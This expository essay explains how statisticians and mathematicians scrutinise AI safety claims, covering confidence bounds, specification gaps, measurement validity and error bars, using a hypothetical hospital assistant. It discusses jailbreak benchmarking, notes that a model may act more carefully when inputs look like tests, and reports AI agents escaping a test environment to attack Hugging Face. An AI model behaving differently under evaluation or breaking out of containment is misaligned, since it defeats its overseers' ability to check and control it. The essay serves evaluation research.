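# How mathematicians and statisticians judge claims about AI safety

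## What mathematicians and statisticians ask of a safety claim

A safety claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system states that the system, in a given use, never causes a given harm, or causes it at most at a stated rate. Developers make such claims when they release a product, and regulators have to weigh them. Critics make the opposite claims, that a system is dangerous or that nobody could ever secure it. Both sides often use test scores or a theorem as evidence. The scores and proofs are usually sound within their limits, but problems tend to arise in how people interpret them, and statisticians and mathematicians have long experience with such problems.

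Suppose a hospital is about to install a chat assistant that runs on a language model, answers questions from patients and staff, and can look up hospital records. In 10,000 test conversations run by its maker, the assistant never disclosed a patient's record to someone with no right to see it. The maker therefore tells the hospital that the assistant doesn't leak records. The hospital has to decide how much of that claim to believe.

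### How a model gets its behaviour

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its parameters, and large models have many billions of them. Engineers start with random values and have a computer adjust them using training data, which at this stage is a huge collection of text. For each passage, the computer calculates the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the word that actually followed. The loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The computer then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats the process many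 times. Later rounds of training use other scores, such as ratings of whole answers, and developers try to instil rules like "do not give out patient records" mostly in these rounds.

This matters for the hospital because no line of code contains that rule for an inspector to find and check. If the assistant follows the rule, it does so through a tendency spread over billions of numbers, and the main way to find out whether it does is to test it.

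Testing a model on its training data proves little, since the model may have fitted the peculiarities of those examples. Developers therefore measure performance on test data, which are examples held back from training. If engineers retrain the model on the examples it failed and run the same test again, the test data have become training data, and a perfect score means much less than it would have the first time.

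### Distributions, bounds and theorems

Test cases come from a probability distribution over inputs, which assigns each possible input the chance that it turns up next. On an ordinary day at the hospital, a question about visiting hours has a high probability, while a message from an estranged husband pretending to be a ward doctor has a low but nonzero one. The maker's 10,000 conversations had their own distribution, which may or may not have included messages like the husband's.

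The harm rate is the probability that one use of the system, with input drawn from a stated source, produces the harm. The assistant's harm rate depends on the source, so its rate of disclosure is undefined unless the source is stated. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs engineers used to train or test a system and the inputs it receives in use.

Nobody can observe a harm rate directly. A test yields a count, from which a statistician computes a confidence bound, a limit produced by a method that errs no more than a stated share of the time, such as 5%. To find the bound, the statistician supposes a true rate and calculates how probable the test result would be. Suppose the assistant disclosed a record in one conversation out of 1,000. The probability of seeing no disclosures in 10,000 conversations would be 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about one in 22,000. If the true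 rate were one in 10,000, the probability would be 37%, so seeing no disclosures is little evidence against that rate. The probability is exactly 5% at a rate of about three in 10,000, which is the 95% upper confidence bound.

The 5% is the method's error rate, meaning that a statistician who used the method for a whole career would set the limit too low in at most about one case in twenty. It doesn't mean that this particular assistant's leak rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. That claim would also require a judgment, made before the test, about how often such assistants tend to leak.

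The calculation relies on a small theorem. Suppose the conversations are independent draws, meaning that they are chosen from one source and that knowing the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. If each has probability p of ending in a disclosure, then n conversations all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Like every theorem, this one derives a conclusion from assumptions. For an AI system, the assumptions include a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, which some person chose. When a correct theorem misleads people, it is because its assumptions don't hold in the case at hand. Here, whether the maker's conversations were independent draws, and whether they came from anything like the hospital's wards, are questions of fact that no proof can settle.

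### Two habits of checking

A statistician who sees the maker's result will probably ask how the data were produced before checking the arithmetic. One question is who wrote the conversations. If staff wrote 100 scripts and a program reworded each one a hundred times, and rewording never changes the outcome, the maker has in effect run 100 tests, and the bound on the harm rate is about 3% instead of 0.03%. Another question is who decided that no record had leaked. If an automatic checker did, and it misses half of all real disclosures, the bound doubles. A third is whether this was the first run or the first clean one after several rounds of repairs.

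The statistician also asks what else could have produced the data. A safe assistant would produce 10,000 clean conversations, but so would an unsafe one if no test user asked for another person's record, if the test version had no connection to the record system, or if the model behaves more carefully when its input looks like a test. More conversations of the same kind would not distinguish between these explanations, so somebody has to find out how the test worked.

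The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is statistical* presents a version of these questions for the general public: where the data came from, how representative they are, how results differ between groups of people, and what happens when circumstances change. The society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) explains that removing names and other direct identifiers from health data no longer guarantees anonymity, because an AI system may identify a patient from a rare combination of attributes. A checker that searched the hospital assistant's answers for names and patient numbers could therefore pass a conversation that revealed a patient's identity. Who gathered the evidence also matters because, according to the same paper, firms often have no incentive to produce evidence that would reveal harm.

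A mathematician is more likely to begin with the claim that the maker wants the hospital to believe, and to ask how the maker defined a disclosure, what the maker assumed, and whether the conclusion follows. Here it doesn't. Finding no disclosure in 10,000 conversations, or even ten million, doesn't prove that there is none in any conversation, because a single disclosure in an untested conversation would refute that claim. The weaker claim, that the rate is at most three disclosures in 10,000 conversations of this kind, does follow at the 95% level if the assumptions hold.

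Even a system whose output is itself a proof needs this scrutiny. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, an invitation to fellow mathematicians, splits the making of an AI system into five stages (define, measure, train, test, deploy) and follows a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities through them. Once mathematicians start to use the tool, the faults appear:

- It returns a formally correct proof, but of a weaker statement than the user intended. The fault is in the definition.
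- Its pass rate is high because the benchmark consists largely of short template problems, and the user needs one hard lemma. The fault is in the measurement.
- It breaks on boundary cases, such as equality and zero denominators, which were rare in the training examples.
- It passes on withheld examples because they reuse the forms and substitutions of the training examples, so the test was never much of a test.

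This is about the most favourable case one could design, since a computer can check every proof the tool produces. Yet the tool can still fall short in four ways, none of them an error of logic. The hospital assistant has no such checker, and similar faults are easy to imagine there, such as a definition of "record" that leaves out appointment times.

Neither habit requires certainty, so it is possible to satisfy people who ask questions like these. The hospital, which has to decide by Monday, gets a smaller claim that it can use. If it expects 1,000 conversations a day, a bound of three in 10,000 means that the clean test can't rule out about two disclosures a week, which is more useful to an administrator than being told the system is "safe".

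### Who does this work

Statisticians have mostly spoken through their professional bodies. In Britain the AI Task Force of the Royal Statistical Society has taken the lead. Its chair, Donna Phillips, wants AI systems "developed, evaluated and governed with rigorous statistical precision" (quoted in Flynn, 2026, *RWDS Big Questions*). The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026), published in March, describes current evaluation of language models as fragmented and inadequate. It recommends that anyone who deploys AI where the stakes are high should check whether the system is working on data similar to its training data, and should show how it performs under distribution shift. The July paper on regulation adds that a single approval is often weak oversight, because developers keep updating their models. It recommends that organisations test whether a replacement model matches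 the old one before it goes live, and that regulators be able to demand evidence that firms have not chosen to produce, such as how a system responds to attempts to re-identify patients. In August the Society wrote to the UK's Minister for AI. The letter, *AI policy and the role of statistics in evaluation and regulation* (2026), warns that the regulatory framework has developed faster than the capability to evaluate the systems under it.

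The slogan "AI is statistics" is stronger than this argument needs, and it is a disputable account of what goes on inside a language model. Hospitals count complications and allow for chance when they compare surgeons, even though surgeons are not statistical models. A bigger limitation is that the recommendations contain no sample sizes or tolerable harm rates, so a regulator who accepted all of them would still have to decide how many test conversations are enough.

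The American Statistical Association told the National Science Foundation in its *ASA Response to NSF Request for Information* (2025) that people often overlook the role of statistical expertise in making AI trustworthy. The Association has an interest in saying so, but some evidence supports it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* reports that only 16% of the studies reviewed used statistical methods when comparing models. Members of the Association have since formed an interest group, StatsUpAI, to give statisticians a leading role in AI research. In December 2026 the Association's magazine, Amstat News, introduced STAI-X, an initiative that grew out of the group.

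David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, attributes the neglect to the competition on public leaderboards that drives AI development. In an April 2025 discussion, summarised in the National Institute of Statistical Sciences' *COPSS-NISS Webinar Explores Leadership in Trustworthy AI*, he said that people in this culture care about making the "number go up" and treat mathematical truths as optional, useful if they help the number. He also told his own field to change and give proper credit to empirical research on methods. Michael I. Jordan of Berkeley, the other speaker, regards AI as a branch of engineering and thinks that trustworthiness depends partly on economic incentives, including arrangements for transparency and audit. Incentives matter in the hospital's case too, because its evidence comes from a company that chose the tests and profits from the result, and refining the confidence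 bound won't change that.

The mathematicians' institutions are newer. Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson organised a focus period on the mathematical science of AI safety at the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute from 3 November to 12 December 2025. According to the institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, many mathematicians wanted to contribute but lacked a way in, so a main aim was to work out guiding questions with people at the forefront of AI development. Speakers included Chris Olah, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on how neural networks do what they do, and Shafi Goldwasser, who talked about using cryptographic methods to verify the output of language models. Levine's invitation, which followed in September 2026, arranges open problems by mathematical field so that probabilists or algebraists can easily find the ones relevant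 to them. Levine treats what AI ought to do, and who decides, as questions for philosophy, ethics, economics and politics, outside the project's scope.

The best-known recruit is Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto. He won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced straight afterwards that he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety. He thought a machine learning lab was the best place to do that work, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* reported harsh criticism of the move. In September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which he co-founded and serves as scientific director. It plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester alongside people who build the most advanced models. Its initial funding is US$10 million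 from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, according to Hemmadi (2026) in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*.

The institute is not part of OpenAI. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes it as unaffiliated with any larger institution or company, and says its first full semester starts in January 2027. Hemmadi mentions both Tsimerman's OpenAI job and his directorship, and Be Giant describes a shift in his focus to the institute, but neither reports that he has resigned from OpenAI. A statistician would keep the connection in mind without treating it as a refutation. Tsimerman has since made his case to a wider public in *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026), an essay published in TIME on 30 November, where he calls mathematics "critical to understanding the theoretical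 foundation of a problem or technology".

Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, sits on the institute's scientific advisory panel. He writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers 2026) that he joined because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. With stakes this high, he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the matter, and he believes that a mathematician's training suits the work. He also reports that Tsimerman readily admits that something like an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety, especially in the short term, than a better theoretical foundation. Tsimerman replies that the situation needs everyone who can help. Levine also suggests in a footnote that, until there is a sound science of AI, the safest path may be not to build superhuman systems at all.

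## Stating a safety claim precisely enough to test or prove

The maker might tell the hospital that "the assistant doesn't leak records," but nobody could test or prove that claim as it stands. Two people could agree on what 10,000 transcripts contain and still disagree about whether the assistant leaks. One may have only the language model in mind and the other the whole installation, or one may count an appointment time as part of a record. The claim therefore needs to be rewritten before anyone tries to test or prove it. Official guidance has begun to put this step first too. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft practices for testing language models, which start with defining the objectives of the evaluation, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

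### What a complete claim contains

A claim that somebody could check has six parts.

| Part | What the hospital might write down |
|---|---|
| System | The model with its instructions and settings, the record look-up, any filter on the answers, and any staff who read answers before they go out |
| Source of inputs | Messages from patients, staff and visitors on these wards over the next year, including people who lie about who they are |
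| Harmful event | The assistant tells someone a fact from a patient's record that this person has no right to know |
| Judge | The hospital's privacy officer, or a checker whose errors the officer has measured |
| Quantifier | Every input, most inputs, or the average over the source |
| Tolerated rate | For example, one conversation in 100,000 |

The answer can depend heavily on which system the claim covers. Suppose a model on its own would leak in one conversation in 1,000, and a filter catches nine out of ten of those leaks. The model and filter together then leak in one conversation in 10,000. If the maker later swaps in a new model, the filter may catch a different share, and the old figure no longer applies.

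The order of quantifiers can change what a claim means. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), a paper on translating mathematics into formal language, uses the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set has a highest point, meaning there is a point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y. Swapping the quantifiers gives "for every y there is an x where the function is at least as high as at y", which is trivial because x can be y itself. The same swap turns "there is a filter that stops every attack" into "for every attack there is a filter that stops it". The second version allows a different filter for each attack, so it is of little use to a hospital that has to install one filter in advance.

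A rate also needs a unit, such as a conversation, a user or a determined attacker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters for research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Researchers usually report an attack success rate. In one older comparison on a Llama 2 model, a method called Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 and another method scored 0.31. But Generation Exploitation had 392 responses to each harmful request, from which a scoring program picked the most promising, while the other method had one. If each response is independently harmful with probability 0.01, at least one of 392 is harmful with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave a smaller Llama 2 model plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a very random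 setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

The hospital has the same problem with snoopers. If each attempt to get at a record has a three in 10,000 chance of working, a snooper whose script makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Four statements in place of one

Once the parts are in place, the maker's sentence turns out to cover at least four different statements. Write p for the tolerated rate.

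1. No leak occurred in the 10,000 test conversations.
2. In a conversation from the same source as the tests, the probability of a leak is at most p.
3. In a conversation from the hospital's own wards, the probability of a leak is at most p.
4. No input can cause a leak.

A competent judge can settle what happened in the tests by reading the transcripts, without using probability. The leak rate on such tests also covers conversations nobody has held yet, so estimating it requires independent draws and a confidence bound, here about three in 10,000. For the leak rate in use, somebody must either sample conversations from the wards or also show that ward conversations resemble the test conversations in whatever affects leaking. The test data can't show that resemblance, since they contain nothing from the wards. The claim about every input needs a proof, which requires a mathematical description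 of the system.

Chouldechova and colleagues would call the test record a descriptive claim and the statements about rates inferential claims, because they go beyond the cases observed. "Safe enough to install" is an evaluative claim. They compare it with a drug trial in which 65% of patients survive three years on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. Even if chance can't explain the difference, whether the new treatment is better also depends on factors such as side effects.

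If no input can cause a leak, both rates are zero. But both rates can be zero even if some input can cause a leak, because neither rate counts inputs that its source never produces, and an attacker may produce those inputs.

### One leak outweighs any number of clean conversations

One leak would refute the claim about every input, but clean transcripts can't prove it unless they cover every input. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) expresses this in terms of mathematical logic. An attacker's claim that an exploit exists is Σ₁ (sigma-one), meaning it has the form "some case passes this check", and one example proves it. The defender's claim that no exploit exists is Π₁ (pi-one), meaning it has the form "every case passes", and if it is true, only a proof can establish it.

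Their main case is from July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained together weaknesses that no test had covered.

A real assistant accepts only finitely many messages, but there are far too many for its maker to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ messages of twenty words. Kang and Kim make the same point about computer memory, where a machine with n bits has at most 2ⁿ states, which is finite but far beyond anyone's power to check.

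Randomness makes the strict claim even harder to establish. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so a safe answer today doesn't guarantee a safe answer to the same question tomorrow. They also give every possible next word some probability, so unless the settings exclude unlikely words, a model could produce any text, including a patient's record. A universal claim about the model alone therefore has to allow a small probability of failure for each input. Otherwise, the claim should be about another part of the system.

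Critics can also misuse the asymmetry. A screenshot of one leak refutes the claim that a model never leaks, but one leak in 10,000 conversations is consistent with a leak rate below one in 1,000.

### Whether the number measures the harm

A claim can have all six parts and still be about the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A computer could apply this definition without error, but the resulting rate would not measure safety. The rate would lack construct validity, a term from psychological testing for the degree to which a score is evidence about what people want to know.

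*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the Oxford review that found so little use of statistics, examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested; the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Coding the articles took judgment, and reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately well, so the general picture is more reliable than the exact percentages. The review also left out tests that companies release without peer review.

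Poor validity can make a system look more dangerous than it is. The 160 "harmful" requests in the 50-tries experiment came from an earlier study, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of them were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but they judged that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case, clearly would not in two, and was borderline in seven. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models at the time.

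Leaving a term undefined can also hide harm. Levine describes a recommendation system meant to benefit users. Its owners don't define "benefit" and instead measure time spent on the platform, so content that makes users angry or addicted scores well.

The judge can distort the number as well. Let α be the true rate of harm, t the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. On average the test will then show a rate of

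tα + f(1 − α).

A judge's overall accuracy is not enough to compare systems by their scores. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each, yet one system scores 0.6 and the other 0.46. These scores would result if the judge had a true positive rate of t = 0.9 and a false positive rate of f = 0.3 on the first system, and t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the second.

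In the hospital's case, an automatic checker that flagged nothing in 10,000 conversations can't be raising many false alarms, but it may be missing real leaks. The privacy officer could find out by planting 200 known leaks among the transcripts and counting how many the checker catches.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) builds on this critique by separating the judge's accuracy from choices about how many attempts to allow and how to combine them. Even with a perfect judge, a success rate based on one response would not be directly comparable to a rate based on 392 responses.

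### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Proofs have a similar weakness. A specification formally states what a system must or must not do, and a specification gap is a difference between that statement and what people wanted. Levine's inequality prover has such a gap when it returns a correct proof of something weaker than the mathematician intended. In a made-up example, she wants to prove x³ + y³ ≥ x²y + xy² for all real numbers, but the tool proves it only for x and y that are zero or more. The proof is valid because the left side minus the right side equals (x + y)(x − y)², which can't be negative for such x and y. But with x = −1 and y = 0, the inequality becomes −1 ≥ 0, which is false. If she overlooks the extra condition, she will wrongly believe that the inequality holds for all real numbers.

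Something close to this happened in November 2025, when Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. In Nguyễn's forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, confirmed that the proof was correct. He added that Erdős had posed two versions, and that the AI had solved the easier one and had apparently not addressed the harder original. Bloom speculated that Erdős had miswritten the easier version, in which case the gap between what he wrote and what he meant predated the AI's proof by decades.

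Such gaps are common. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 statements in all. Automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, and for 398 of them a computer could certify the defect. The variants overlap, so these counts are not error rates. Some defects come from Lean's conventions, under which 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and dividing by zero gives zero. Others come from contradictory conditions, which make a theorem true only because no case can meet them. The hospital could receive a claim that is true for a similar reason. "Every record that the assistant retrieved went to someone entitled to see it" is true if the test version had no connection to the records and so retrieved none.

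A specification can also be too strong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of formally verified code, says a specification should rule out incorrect programs without excluding acceptable ones. The rule "Never mention a patient" would prevent leaks, but it would also stop the assistant from answering a ward doctor. A person who knows what the specification is for has to judge how strong it should be. When the research organisation Epoch AI had software translate 17 mathematical problems into Lean for a benchmark, Bloom read every translation to check it against the original.

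### Harms that resist definition

This approach is limited because many of the harms people care about most will never have complete definitions. Nobody has a formula for manipulation or for treating a patient with contempt, and people disagree about what counts as hate speech. Timothy Nguyen notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that formal verification either scales poorly to modern systems or works only where people can specify correctness precisely.

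A partial definition still supports a partial claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This is reasonable evidence that the system can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but it falls far short of showing human-level reasoning. Nguyen likewise thinks conceptual rigour is valuable because it makes clear what someone is asserting and how far the claim extends, and that it needn't produce a final definition.

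The right partial definition depends on the claim. Let H be the harm itself, A a narrower event that H includes, and B a broader event that includes H, so that their probabilities satisfy P(A) ≤ P(H) ≤ P(B). A low rate of B shows that H is rare, but a low rate of A doesn't, because H can happen without A. Someone who wants to show that the assistant is safe should therefore define a leak too broadly, for instance as telling any fact from a patient's record to anyone whose right to know it the hospital hasn't confirmed. This will produce false alarms that staff have to review. Someone who wants to show danger needs a narrow definition, such as giving a patient's full name and diagnosis to someone with no right to know them, because a high rate of B proves little about H. Theorems that define "hallucination" (a model's confident falsehoods) so broadly that it covers nearly any error have this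 weakness. Any definition broad enough to include all contempt or manipulation may also include ordinary conversation, in which case the hospital has to rely on people's judgment.

For records, the hospital could do better by having an ordinary program check the user's login before any record reaches the model. An engineer might then prove, for every input, that no record reaches the model unless the logged-in user has a right to see it, because that claim is only about a short program, not the model. The proof wouldn't cover a doctor who walks away from an unlocked screen, or a model that repeats to one user what it looked up for another.

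## Reading safety test scores: error bars, sample sizes and comparisons

A login check can stop the assistant from leaking records to the wrong user but not from giving bad medical advice, which, unlike a leak, is common enough to turn up in tests. Suppose the maker asks the assistant 400 patient questions, and a doctor judges 380 of the answers (95%) to be safe. The hospital wants to know how far the true rate might be from 95%, and whether a rival assistant that scored 92% on the same questions is really worse.

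### The error bar on a score

Give each answer a score of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, and let p be the true probability of a safe answer. A score differs from p by 1 − p with probability p, and by p with probability 1 − p. The average squared difference, or variance, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of n scores has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error:

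SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p at 0.95 and n at 400, the standard error is 1.09 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, the average approximately follows a normal distribution when n is large, so it falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time. The margin of error is therefore about 2.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 92.9% to 97.1%. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

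*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the usual starting point for this kind of analysis. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, and recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score. At the time, researchers usually printed the highest score in bold without checking whether chance could explain the lead. NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute have since proposed guidelines for evaluators that include reporting confidence intervals, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026).

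Researchers have been slow to adopt these methods. The Oxford review found that 16% of the benchmark papers it covered used statistics in comparisons, but this doesn't show how often developers put error bars in system cards, the safety documents they publish with their models. A reader can often calculate the simplest error bar from the score and the number of prompts, but the adjustments below need information that only the tester has.

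### Forty questions asked ten ways

Suppose staff wrote only 40 templates, and a program paraphrased each one ten times to produce the 400 prompts. Answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to be safe or unsafe together. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two answers from the same template. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers from different templates, and 1 if they always match.

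For a template with m paraphrases, the variance of the summed scores has a part mp(1 − p) from the individual scores and a part m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) from the pairs. The total is larger than for independent draws by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten paraphrases and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 400 prompts carry as much information as 400/5.5, or about 73, independent ones, and the margin grows from 2.1 to 5.0 points. If someone ignored the paraphrases and reported 2.1, the interval would contain the true rate only about 60% of the time. The maker would do better to pay for new questions, because more paraphrases would hardly help: the effective sample can never exceed 40/0.5, or 80.

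A correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and real values vary. Miller gives a formula that takes the correlation from the data, and tests it on Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. On a third test, the factor was 1.10.

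### When the test is small

The 5.0-point margin puts the top of the interval slightly above 100%, which is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers shouldn't use the normal approximation on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew 100 true success rates at random, simulated 200 tests at each rate for each of four test sizes, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worse with a perfect score, because the formula then gives a margin of zero.

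For a single score they recommend either a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that every true rate is equally likely, or the Wilson interval. Wilson's method asks which true rates would make the observed score unsurprising, and uses the standard error belonging to each candidate rate rather than to the observed score. If s is the observed score and z is 1.96, the limits are

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

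| Test result | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 answers safe | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 95% safe, effective sample of 73 | 90% to 100% | 87% to 98% |
| 380 of 400 answers safe | 92.9% to 97.1% | 92.4% to 96.7% |

With 400 independent questions, Wilson's formula and the normal approximation give nearly the same interval. With an effective sample of 73, Wilson's formula gives the hospital an upper limit of 13% for the share of answers that could be unsafe, compared with 10% from the normal approximation. Putting an effective sample size into Wilson's formula is only a rough remedy.

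The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Miller relies on the central limit theorem for tests with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation works when its assumptions hold, but argue that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to compute. Their simulations gave the Bayesian interval an advantage, since they drew the true rates from the distribution it assumes. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the normal ones.

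Error bars for small tests are harder to get right when the questions are built from templates. In the same simulations, even Miller's clustered formula gave intervals that were too narrow when data were scarce, and only a Bayesian model that allowed for differences between groups of questions had the right coverage. Statisticians have not settled on a method for every case. Arawjo, who introduces the free statistics package evalstats, also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate. For differences between two systems tested on the same questions, however, Arawjo found that an older interval by Bonett and Price works better than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method.

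### Asking the same question again

Because a language model's answers depend partly on chance, the maker might ask each question several times. Let x be the probability of a safe answer to a particular question, and K the number of answers to each. The variance of the average score is then

(variance of x between questions + average of x(1 − x)/K) / n.

Only the second part shrinks as K grows. Miller considers a case where x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Ten answers to each of 400 questions therefore give a much less precise score than one answer to each of 4,000 questions.

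Miller also warns against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, to get a steadier score. In one constructed example, lowering it raises the average score from 67% to 75% with no change in the model. So the hospital should see results at the temperature its patients will use.

How much repetition helps also depends on what the tester wants to estimate. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Enough repetition shrinks the error bar on benchmark accuracy towards zero, but not the error bar on generalized accuracy, because a different set of questions would have given a different score. So there can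 be strong evidence that two models differ on one benchmark but only weak evidence that they differ on similar questions. The hospital needs to know generalized accuracy because its patients will ask new questions.

The report also demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, describes results for 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method gave similar scores to simple averaging with narrower intervals, but it required more assumptions about how difficulty varies.

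It can also reveal differences that an average hides. The models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid, but they answered each table question more consistently. Similarly, hospital staff could block the problem topics if the assistant always answered the same 20 questions out of 400 badly, but they couldn't do this if every question had a 5% chance of a bad answer.

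### Comparing two assistants

The rival assistant gave safe answers to 368 of the 400 questions, or 92%. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 1.74 points. The margin of error is then 3.4 points, so chance could explain the 3-point gap between the two assistants.

This calculation doesn't account for both assistants answering the same questions. Assume again that the 400 questions are independent, and suppose the results were as follows.

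| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| First assistant safe | 364 | 16 |
| First assistant unsafe | 4 | 16 |

Questions that both assistants got right or both got wrong don't help show which is safer. The difference in scores is 1 on 16 questions, −1 on 4 and 0 on the rest, and the standard error of its average is √((20/400 − 0.03²)/400), or 1.11 points. The interval for the first assistant's lead is now 0.8 to 5.2 points, which excludes zero, so the lead is statistically significant. McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion more directly. If the two were equally safe, each of the 20 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either assistant, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur only 1.2% of the time.

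When two models take the same test, Miller recommends pairing their scores question by question. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, and pairing cancels out this shared difficulty. In an invented example, the model Dreadnought beats Galleon by about 3 points on each of two tests out of three. After pairing, and adjusting for clusters where needed, the only statistically significant result is Galleon's win on the third test.

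Before running a comparison, the tester should also work out its power, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)²v/δ²,

where δ is the true difference and v is the variance of the paired differences. With the disagreement seen here, detecting 3 points takes about 430 questions and detecting 1 point takes about 3,900. Miller's example, which assumes more disagreement between the models, needs 969 questions to detect 3 points.

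Low statistical power helps a developer who wants to replace a model, because a small test will probably find "no significant difference" even if the new model is somewhat more dangerous. A hospital that can accept an increase of 1 percentage point in unsafe answers should ask for a confidence interval for the increase that lies entirely below that limit, which is much harder to show.

### Many tests and the best of many runs

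If two equally safe assistants are compared on 20 independent categories of harm, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by 20 and counts a difference only if it is significant at the 0.25% level. This is too strict when the comparisons share questions, because their errors tend to be correlated. Arawjo recommends a method by Romano and Wolf for that case, which accounts for the correlations, with at least 30 questions.

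Another approach, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study that includes a safety benchmark, applied it to the main tests and labelled the analyses of single benchmarks exploratory. Those exploratory results deserve less weight.

Unlike a search for differences, approval needs no correction for multiple comparisons if the hospital installs the assistant only when all 20 of the 95% upper bounds on harm rates fall below its limit. If a category is truly unsafe, the hospital can approve the assistant only if that category's bound is too low, which has a probability of at most 5%. The maker does need a correction if it advertises whichever categories passed.

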